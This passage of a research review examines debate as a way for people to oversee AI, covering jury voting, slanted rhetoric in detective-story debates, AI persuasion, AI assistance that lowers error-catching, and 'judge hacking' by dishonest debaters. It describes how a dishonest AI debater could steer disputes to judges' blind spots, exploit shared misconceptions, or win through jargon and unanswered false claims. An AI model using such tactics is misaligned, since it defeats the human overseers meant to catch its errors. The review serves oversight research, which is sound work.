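where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* jurors are right. If *p* is above 50%, this chance approaches certainty as the jury grows. If *p* is below 50%, it approaches zero. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) accordingly describes the theorem as resting "on a knife's edge". The table includes the accuracies of 58% and 44% from Carro and colleagues' experiment.

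| Accuracy of each juror | 3 jurors | 11 jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 58% | 62% | 71% | 95% |
| 44% | 41% | 34% | 11% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

The majority of an eleven-person jury is right 75% of the time if each juror is right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A jury is therefore more accurate than a single juror when its members are usually right, and less accurate when mistaken beliefs make them usually wrong.

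### Votes among people who read the same debate

Carro and colleagues simulated juries by sorting 216 of their existing participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then working out how each group would have voted. Most members began with the right general belief in half the groups and with the mistaken one in the other half. The votes were counted in two ways, equally and weighted by each person's confidence. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate.

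| Belief of most group members | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| Mistaken | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |
| All groups | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any method the researchers tried with people, but the rise of nearly 20 points came mostly from reading the debate. In the experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right 59% of the time after a debate, so equal voting added about four points and weighted voting about seven. The jury theorem predicts a four-point gain for three independent jurors who are each right 59% of the time. Developers would have to decide whether the gain from voting justifies paying three people for each verdict.

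Groups in which most members started out mistaken improved greatly, but they still voted for the wrong side more often than the right one.

Combining verdicts also worked well in Khan and colleagues' story debates, where judges had no earlier beliefs to push them towards the same mistakes.

### Discussion among jurors

In one condition, juries of two to four participants discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another condition, each participant exchanged short messages with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant increase. In both conditions, the conversations made people about five points more confident but not noticeably more accurate. Discussion among jurors may not have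 helped because they had all read the same transcript and had little new evidence to offer one another.

Discussion among copies of a single model could reduce accuracy. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and prompted two to hold one belief and the third to hold the opposite. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. When consensus was not required, the figures were 25% and 8%.

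This conformity led judges away from the right answer more often than towards it. In panels that did not need a consensus, minority judges whose prompts gave them the right belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while those given the mistaken belief switched to the right answer 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed several models with different personas. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The models and the personas changed together, so it is unclear which helped.

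They also found no reliable gain from increasing panels from three judges to seven. In the jury theorem, a larger jury does better because the side with the right answer tends to build up a larger lead. That could not happen in this experiment, because they had fixed the majority at a single judge in both sizes, 2 to 1 and 4 to 3, and made the mistaken side the majority in half the panels.

### When jurors share their mistakes

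The theorem's assumption of independence is the hardest condition to meet. For example, jurors might each be right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions but, because of a shared misconception, only 30% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 60%, and the correlation between two jurors' mistakes is just 0.125. With 11 such jurors, the majority is right 71% of the time, not much below the 75% it would reach if their mistakes were independent. With 101, it is right only 75% of the time, compared with 98% under independence. Larger juries can do no better, because the majority is already almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second.

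Voting may therefore conceal a misconception by making the verdict more decisive. On the questions where each juror is right 30% of the time, a dishonest debater beats a single judge 70% of the time and a jury of eleven 92% of the time. If dishonest debaters can steer disputes towards such questions, this tactic will succeed more reliably with a jury than with a single judge. Voudouris argued in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that juries help when jurors' mistakes are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify a bias that the jurors share.

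Researchers have measured these correlations most closely in language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges' mistakes have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about as much as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. On one set of questions φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

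The panel of nine models was right on 72% of the 1,000 questions, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Its best member scored 71.8% alone. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their mistakes were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72% and 94%, even when they used the right answers, because the nine votes held only about as much information as two independent ones.

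Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts. On one test, taking the majority of five verdicts instead of a single verdict raised a small model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than would be expected if their votes were independent.

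People seem to be more varied jurors than the models. Kohli's estimates for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice those for the models. But that study used the majority opinion of 100 people as its answer key, so a mistake that most people share would count as the right answer. The human figures therefore leave out shared mistakes, which harm a jury's accuracy the most.

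Choosing jurors with different backgrounds could reduce the overlap between their mistakes, but for the questions debate is meant for, nobody knows in advance which jurors are mistaken. Developers could ask jurors for their views beforehand, as Carro and colleagues did, and give less weight to a verdict if jurors split according to those views, but a misconception that every juror holds would produce no split.

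## Detective-story debates with slanted rhetoric

Jurors with different beliefs may still be swayed by the same style of argument. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University reported an experiment on whether rhetoric can win votes in a debate regardless of which side is right. They generated debates about detective stories, slanted one side's rhetoric, and checked whether more judges voted for that side.

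### Four mysteries, six turns and four kinds of slant

The stories concern a missing quarterback and the thefts of a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. Judges read only the debate, not the story.

Each side had three turns. It first recounted facts that suited its case without accusing anyone, then accused its suspect, and finally argued that the other side's suspect was innocent. The models could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. In the necklace story, for example, a hostess leaves her necklace on her bed during a dinner party. The culprit, Fiona, wears pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel whose suit has large pockets, but the hostess hung up his coat when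 he arrived.

The researchers slanted the accusation and rebuttal of one side in four ways:

- Anchoring: the debater picks one fact from the opening, measures everything else against it, and returns to it at the end.
- Overlooked fallacies: the debater relies on one of seven errors of reasoning, such as presenting two explanations as if no others were possible.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or technical terms, so that a small discrepancy about timing becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
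- Verbosity: the debater adds a second reason, with its own facts and explanation.

Each of the four stories had one debate without slant and 16 with it. The researchers applied each of the four kinds of slant to each side in turn and made two versions of each combination, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

### Separating persuasion from correctness

Suppose the right side wins 70% of debates without slanted rhetoric, and 60% when the wrong side uses jargon. The jargon might have persuaded judges, or it might have confused them and made their verdicts more random. Having the right side use the jargon instead would distinguish these explanations. The right side should then win more than 70% of debates if jargon persuades judges, and less than 70% if it confuses them.

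Liu and colleagues therefore measured votes for the slanted side, whether or not it was right. Let P be the chance that a judge chooses the first speaker. Let X be 1 if the first speaker has the slant, −1 if the second speaker has it, and 0 if neither does. Their model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βX.

Here α is the judges' leaning towards the first speaker when neither side has a slant, and β is the pull of the slant, which the model assumes is equally strong in both directions. The estimates were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β, so a slant multiplied the odds of winning a vote by e^0.366, or 1.44. To express this in percentage points, the researchers took half the difference between the two slanted conditions:

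Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)] = ½(69.3% − 52.0%) ≈ 8.6 points,

where σ applies the logit rule to turn log-odds back into a probability.

The analysis covers 369 people, each of whom judged one debate. The 95% interval for the shift runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points (*p* = 0.002), so the slants did win votes overall. The raw figures are less tidy than the model:

| Side with the slant | Judges | Chose the first speaker | Model's estimate |
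|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The first speaker won no more votes with a slanted argument than without one. The whole effect came from debates in which the second speaker's argument was slanted. Chance could just about explain this, since only 72 people judged the debates without slant. Slanting may instead have helped only the second speaker.

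The separate effects were all positive, but none was statistically significant:

| Slant | Shift in points (95% interval) | Judges who identified the side and the slant |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | 8% |
| Overlooked fallacies | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | 8% |
| Jargon | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | 8% |
| Verbosity | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | 21% |

Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind of slant, while reliably detecting a shift of 8.6 points would take roughly 260. The differences between the four estimates are well within what chance would produce, so the experiment gives no basis for ranking them.

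### What judges noticed and how they explained their verdicts

After giving their verdicts, 55% of the judges who had read a slanted debate reported biased arguing, as did 49% of those whose debate had no slant. Only 30% of the judges of slanted debates could name the slanted side.

Judges who named the slanted side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the slant may have helped them resist it. But the question came after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who named the slanted side were also about as accurate as the others, at 52% compared with 51%. A judge who discounts slanted arguments will reject the right side whenever it is the slanted one.

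Many judges also explained their verdicts in writing, and Liu and colleagues sorted 242 of these explanations by the kind of evidence they relied on. Judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Almost all of this difference comes from the necklace story. There, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right, compared with four of the other 16. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, and in the remaining two stories hardly anyone cited any. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would therefore help only when that evidence settles the case.

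Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the slant either. Judges who relied on it sided with the slanted debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained a verdict on a slanted debate. Those who relied on contradictions in the story or testimony sided with the slanted debater in only two of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to draw a conclusion from.

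### Whether the slants compromise debate

These debates were not working well even without slanted rhetoric, although the paper's title claims that cognitive biases compromise debate. The published counts imply that judges were right 51% of the time without slant and 52% with it. The average hardly changed because judges did better when the right side had the slant and worse when the wrong side did. Assuming an even split between these two cases, judges were right about 60% of the time in the first and 43% in the second.

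In other settings, slanted rhetoric this strong would be a serious problem mainly in close debates, where the evidence doesn't strongly favor either side. If slant always changes the log-odds by 0.366, a wrong side that uses it would reduce accuracy from 88%, the figure in Khan and colleagues' story debates, to 84%, but from 58% to 49%. The right side needs to win at least 59% of debates without slant to keep its majority against a slanted opponent.

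The opponents could not answer the slanted rhetoric, which is the largest gap in the case against debate. The researchers rewrote only the slanted side's turns and left the other side's unchanged, so nobody could translate the jargon, point out the fallacy or answer the extra reason. Even in the original debates, each model replied to a fixed summary of its opponent's position, not to the opponent's words. Liu and colleagues write that rhetoric can sway judges "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", but their experiment did not give the opposing side that opportunity. It therefore does not show whether a live opponent would have removed much of the effect or failed to get the point across to judges.

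It also did not test debates in which both sides used a slant. Debaters trained against each other would both have a reason to use whatever rhetoric wins votes. Equal slants cancel out in the model, but in practice they could also obscure the evidence that would have distinguished the two sides.

The researchers screened the slanted debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the slanted side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated the debate again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, rather than rhetoric in general. This screening makes the result less relevant to ordinary debates but more relevant to training, which also selects for whatever wins and does so much more thoroughly.

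Model judges do not seem to be a safe alternative. Across the final set, the six models were right 78% of the time when the slant was on the correct side and 28% when it was on the wrong side. This is a shift of 25 points, although the screening guaranteed movement in this direction. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when there was no opponent. Language models reviewing scientific papers favoured confident wording even when the content was the same.

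With only four stories, it is also hard to know how far the result generalizes. The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points accounts for variation among judges but not among stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but the order was fixed within each story, so the gap may come from differences between the stories. The table below compares the judges with the website's readers, who had the full story. Its third column counts only the readers' guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate, and its last column covers judges who explained their verdicts.

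| Story | Right side spoke | Readers' votes for the culprit | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 84% | 72% |
| Necklace | First | 53% | 66% |
| Briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% |
| Trophy | Second | 86% | 51% |

When the right side spoke second, judges did 29 and 35 points worse than the readers. When it spoke first, they did 12 points worse in one story and 13 points better in the other. Story difficulty therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, and speaking first may itself be an advantage with human judges. But the readers could vote on every suspect, and the debaters may have had better material in some stories than in others.

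The debates were only about 600 to 800 words long, and the judges were online recruits from 35 countries who had done one short practice debate. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, trained their judges and kept the best. Better judges might resist the slants, although people who reported having judged debates before were no more accurate here, and those who reported already knowing about the bias used in their debate followed it just as often. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

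The results support the claim that a debater can win votes through presentation when the evidence is close and the opponent doesn't respond to the tactic. They don't show that debate is more vulnerable to this than the alternatives, because the experiment had no consultancy condition and no unaided judges. A rater in ordinary RLHF would see the same jargon with no opposing case.

### Longer and more technical, but no deeper

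Verbosity and jargon make an argument more complex without adding levels to the claim tree. The verbose debater puts a second reason next to the first, which makes the tree wider. Jargon leaves the tree unchanged but makes each claim harder to understand. Both slants were estimated to gain votes, whereas they should have lost votes if people simply disliked complexity. These judges had to open every turn before voting, so unlike the judge in the depth model, they could not avoid the longer or harder passages. Complexity might impress people unless they can skip it, in which case it might repel them.

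The verbosity result does not separate the effect of extra words from the effect of extra reasons. The researchers' plan gave the verbose side 12 sentences over its last two turns instead of eight, and the additional four contained new arguments. One judge of a verbose debate preferred the case against the colonel because it drew attention to his large pockets. The pockets were the second reason for suspecting him in the plan, and only the verbose version was meant to include that reason. This judge may have responded to additional evidence, which is not obviously a bias.

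Research on single speakers suggests that both wording and content can affect what people believe. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, and roughly halving the length of its replies did not noticeably weaken their effect. Belief fell by an average of 11.6 points when the AI was told only to provide facts and counterarguments, but by 3.8 points when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

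Parrish and colleagues had already found that judges of debates about stories favoured the longer of two arguments. Khan and colleagues found that lengthening both sides' arguments had little effect on accuracy. A difference in length between the sides may therefore matter more than total length. Limiting both debaters' word counts, as Carro and colleagues did, removes most of that difference, but a debater can still fill an argument with jargon.

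Jargon can make a weak explanation seem better. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) found across nine experiments with 6,698 people that jargon made explanations more satisfying but harder to understand. Readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in the explanation. The effect shrank when people first tried to write an explanation themselves, which a debate protocol could ask judges to do. But Huang and Wang (2024) found that jargon made corrections of climate change misinformation less effective when readers had no particular goal, and more effective when they had been told to concentrate on accuracy. Debate judges are supposed to concentrate on accuracy, so they may be more like the second group.

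### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of human and AI persuaders, also suggests that the amount of information matters for persuasion. The study included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person or an AI tried to increase a participant's agreement with a position on UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than they did.

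The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, which reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. With these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than the debaters were after eight hours of coaching. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, they could not tell which mattered more.

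The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners also could not tell when they were hearing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05).

This is worrying for any judge who hears a single AI, but debate should reduce the advantage. Both debaters are AI systems with the same speed and word limit, so neither can win just by supplying more text. An opponent can also challenge a false claim that the judge would have missed. Policy opinions can't be checked against known answers, so people who changed their minds in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had not necessarily made a mistake. On questions with known answers, Rahman and colleagues found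 that debate made judges more accurate and consultancy did not.

Equal word limits may still favour a debater who makes many false claims. If refuting a claim takes twice as many words as making it, an opponent with the same limit can refute at most half of the claims. A judge who counts the unanswered claims will side with the debater who made them. Recursive debate avoids this if the judge treats one exposed flaw as decisive, because the opponent then needs to refute only one claim.

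Debate would be vulnerable to persuasion even though the effects often fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an assistant that subtly promoted a policy during everyday use changed opinions far less than one openly persuasive conversation did. A debate judge is more like the person in that single conversation, because the judge reads attentively and gives a verdict straight away. Training would use that verdict as a reward even if the judge changed their mind the next day.

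## What AI assistance does to a checker's accuracy

In most of these experiments, AI systems tried to persuade the judges. Developers could also give a judge an AI assistant that helps check an answer, for example by suggesting what to look up. But if judges simply adopt the assistant's opinion, their verdicts will repeat its mistakes.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Early results were encouraging. In their 2022 trial, Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model while they answered multiple-choice questions. Together they did better than either did alone:

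| Task | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Story questions, five-minute limit | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

Participants said they cross-examined the model. For example, some asked about each option in a separate conversation to expose inconsistencies. If cross-examination explained the improvement, it would be good news for oversight, because people would be finding the model's mistakes.

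*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reanalyses the transcripts and suggests a less hopeful explanation: people may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

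A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. With four options per question, people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest will be right about 57% of the time, as the participants were. The model was also right 57% of the time when asked directly. If it did equally well on the questions people didn't know, deferring to it would give

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is what people and the model scored together. The close match may be a coincidence, since people also have partial knowledge and the model was probably worse at questions that people found hard.

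The transcripts also can't show whether long conversations caused mistakes, because hard questions may have led to both more messages and more mistakes. And the explanation doesn't fit the story questions, where nobody knew the answers beforehand and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

Where people do use this strategy, it stops working as oversight once the model is strong enough, because people correct the model only when they have information it lacks. If the model has all the information they have, the pair is exactly as accurate as the model alone. They would never catch a model that lied only about things they didn't know.

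### Checking an answer after seeing it

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each had two possible answers, and the AI was right about 75% of them.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, describes the first experiment in detail. The 192 participants each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could then change their answers. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Before the conversation, participants were right 55% of the time. Afterwards, those who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. Both groups would have scored 75% by always choosing the answer the model gave when asked directly.

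The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but people who had read them were more accurate when the model was wrong (*p* < 0.001). They were also less inclined to follow the model. The conversation typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about three, compared with five for people who had not read the arguments. Someone who began 50% confident in that answer would therefore move to about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance, so it needs replication.

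The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had first chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model had changed its answer. In another 40, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model or pieced together the right answer from its replies. Participants would find it harder to catch a wrong answer this way if the model's statements were consistent.

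In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability for each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final judgement. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the one word that differed between the options.

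The research questions did not improve accuracy. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (*p* = 0.19). Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that only 39% of them would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and so concluded that it was right. This is partly reasonable. Suppose research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident in the AI and finds no problem should then be

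0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%

confident. But that person's confidence should drop to zero whenever the research exposes a mistake, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment it rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. With only 12 wrong answers, a few unusually misleading questions could also have contributed.

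Another ten people did the research without AI help and were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had it. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The scores of people who had seen the AI's answer varied much less, as one would expect if most of them followed it. But the researchers did not assign people to this small group at random.

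### How an average can hide missed errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger study, measured how often assisted people correct an AI's mistakes. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from institutions including Stanford and the UK's AISI. In some tasks, people decided whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people judged each item without help, three with one assistant and three with another, and the most common answer in each group counted as that group's judgement.

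One assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The other, Gemini 3 Flash, split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares people's accuracy with and without each assistant, and separates the items that the assistant's model got right on its own from those it got wrong.

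| Assistant | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, so the gain of 7.3 points applies to 65.3% of items and the loss of 16.1 points to the other 34.7%:

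0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points.

In general, if the AI's error rate is *e*, people gain *G* points where it is right and lose *L* points where it is wrong, their accuracy changes by

(1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*.

The next table applies Sonnet's values of *G* and *L* to other error rates. The last two columns show how many AI errors people would fail to correct in 1,000 items.

| AI's error rate | Change in people's accuracy | Missed without the assistant | Missed with it |
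|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.4 points | 317 | 397 |
| 35% | −0.9 points | 222 | 278 |
| 20% | +2.6 points | 127 | 159 |
| 5% | +6.1 points | 32 | 40 |

The assistant raises average accuracy if the AI's error rate is below 31% and lowers it if the rate is higher. A more accurate AI therefore makes the assistant look more useful, even though people miss about 25% more of the AI's errors with the assistant in every row. In practice, *G* and *L* would also change, because a more accurate AI's remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

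People's average accuracy can rise just because they defer to the AI more. If an AI is right 75% of the time and people agree with it ten percentage points more often whether or not it is right, their accuracy rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points, even though they have become no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The differences in accuracy between them were close to what would happen if people had just agreed with the AI more often with some presentations than with others.

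For training, the missed errors matter more than the average suggests, because each one rewards a wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so some of the differences may reflect who took part. Averaging individual judgements and weighting the eight datasets equally gives somewhat smaller losses of 12.6 and 10.8 points where the AI was wrong. Some of the AI's supposed mistakes are also debatable. In one dataset, the right answer was whichever of two replies a user had preferred, and the judges could not see the earlier conversation that might have explained the preference.

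### Assistance that does less harm

Other studies have found smaller losses or none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two leading answers to 122 questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. They still adopted the AI's wrong answers more than half the time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that assisted reviewers of legal cases caught most of the AI's mistakes, and that they gained more from following good recommendations than they lost from following bad ones.

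People's accuracy also depends on what the assistant shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among people. Using people's verdicts for the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and the AI's verdicts for the rest, raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when those people could also see the AI's search results and selected evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. The benefit of seeing evidence disappeared as people became more practised at the task. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Judges in the story debates similarly benefited more from quotes than from the arguments around them.

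People can also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people rejected wrong advice 80% of the time when it conflicted with their own first choice. They were also reluctant to accept correct advice, which lowered their overall accuracy.

### What an opposing debater could add

An assistant that has made a mistake usually has no incentive to expose it, whereas an opposing debater wins by exposing it. Listing an alternative answer is not enough to correct the mistake. When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but also listed the right one, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a deception dataset and 16% in the dataset about preferred replies.

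One item shows what a debater committed to one side might add. A user asks a chatbot about their risk of an eating disorder, and its answer assumes the user is male. The user then asks what gender it thinks they are, and the chatbot replies that it has no information about that. All three people without an assistant correctly judged this reply deceptive. Sonnet's list gave a confident reason for calling the reply truthful but only a tentative one for calling it deceptive, beginning with "one could argue". Two of the three people who saw the list chose the wrong answer. A debater arguing that the reply was deceptive would have had a strong incentive to emphasize that it contradicted the chatbot's earlier assumption.

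However, an opponent also attacks right answers. As Recchia and colleagues point out, Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study compared "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers, with "open debate", in which a second debater opposes that answer. With weak models as judges, open debate had no consistent overall advantage. It made judges more accurate when the AI's preferred answer was wrong and less accurate when it was right. The assistants in Shi and colleagues' study had the reverse effect on people. If an opponent raises accuracy by 20 points where the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 where the AI is right, average accuracy rises only if the AI's error rate is above 20%. Developers might still accept a lower average to catch more errors.

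People may also find disagreement hard to handle. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested advice from panels of AI systems. People relied too much on unanimous panels, and a dissenting minority reduced this overreliance. But sharply divided panels confused people and made them less accurate. A debate between two AI systems is always evenly divided, although the judge can see each side answer the other.

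Open consultancy is closer than ordinary consultancy to the advice a judge would actually get. It is also harder to beat, because a judge who always agrees with the AI is right as often as the AI is, whereas in ordinary consultancy that judge would be right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

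Researchers could run that test by randomly assigning people to judge the same AI answers with no help, with the AI's own argument, or with that argument and an opponent's replies. An AI arguing alone would need as many words as both debaters together, and the researchers would have to report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers. They could also vary whether judges know which answer the AI gave, because a judge who expects the AI to be right may discount the opponent's replies.

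Distinguishing a correction rate of 37% from one of 21% would take about 120 independent verdicts per group on answers the AI got wrong. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, researchers would have to collect about 2,400 verdicts per group to get that many. They could include extra wrong answers so that fewer verdicts are needed, but judges might then learn to distrust the AI more than they would in real use.

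A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, many with expert notes on where the reasoning fails. Researchers could use these notes to check whether an opponent helped the judge find the actual mistake or only made the judge more suspicious.

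## Protocols that limit what the judge must get right

Assistants and juries are meant to make human judges more accurate, whereas theorists have mostly tried to redesign debate so that the human has less to decide. In the most minimal designs, the human rules on one small claim without reading the rest of the argument. This is safe only if the debaters cannot choose a claim that the human will get wrong.

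### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

In a February 2026 talk, Voudouris argued that debaters can steer a dispute towards the judge's blind spots. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) develops this argument, and Carro and colleagues describe the paper as an urgent call for solutions.

Some invented numbers show how serious this could be. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of leaves, and the mistakes fall on them independently. If a debate ended at a random leaf, the judge would be wrong in one debate in a hundred. But if a dishonest debater can reach 200 different leaves, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is

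1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A debater who knows where the mistake is and can lead the dispute there could therefore win up to 87% of debates. A dishonest debater attacking a correct argument needs a true leaf that the judge will call false. To defend a wrong answer, the debater has to build an argument whose only false leaf is one the judge will call true, as Alice did with the number 51 when she miscounted the primes.

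The chance of at least one mistake rises quickly with the number of leaves:

| Leaves within reach | Judge wrong about 1% | Judge wrong about 0.1% | Judge wrong about 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 59,049 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The last row shows a tree of depth ten with three responses to every claim. In a recursive debate, extra depth adds little to what the judge has to read, but it gives a dishonest debater many more places to look for a mistake.

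The useful measure is therefore how often a debater can find a mistake the judge would make and lead the dispute to it, not the judge's average accuracy. Real mistakes also tend to cluster. If the judge is wrong about 20% of leaves in one subject out of 20 and never wrong elsewhere, the average error rate is still 1%. Debates in the other 19 subjects are then safe unless a debater can bring in the error-prone one. In that subject, the dishonest debater almost always has a mistake to exploit and can find it easily.

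Judge hacking may not take much training. Arcadia Alignment found that picking the best of several responses, without changing the model, was enough to produce it in some cases.

### Letting one debater overrule the judge

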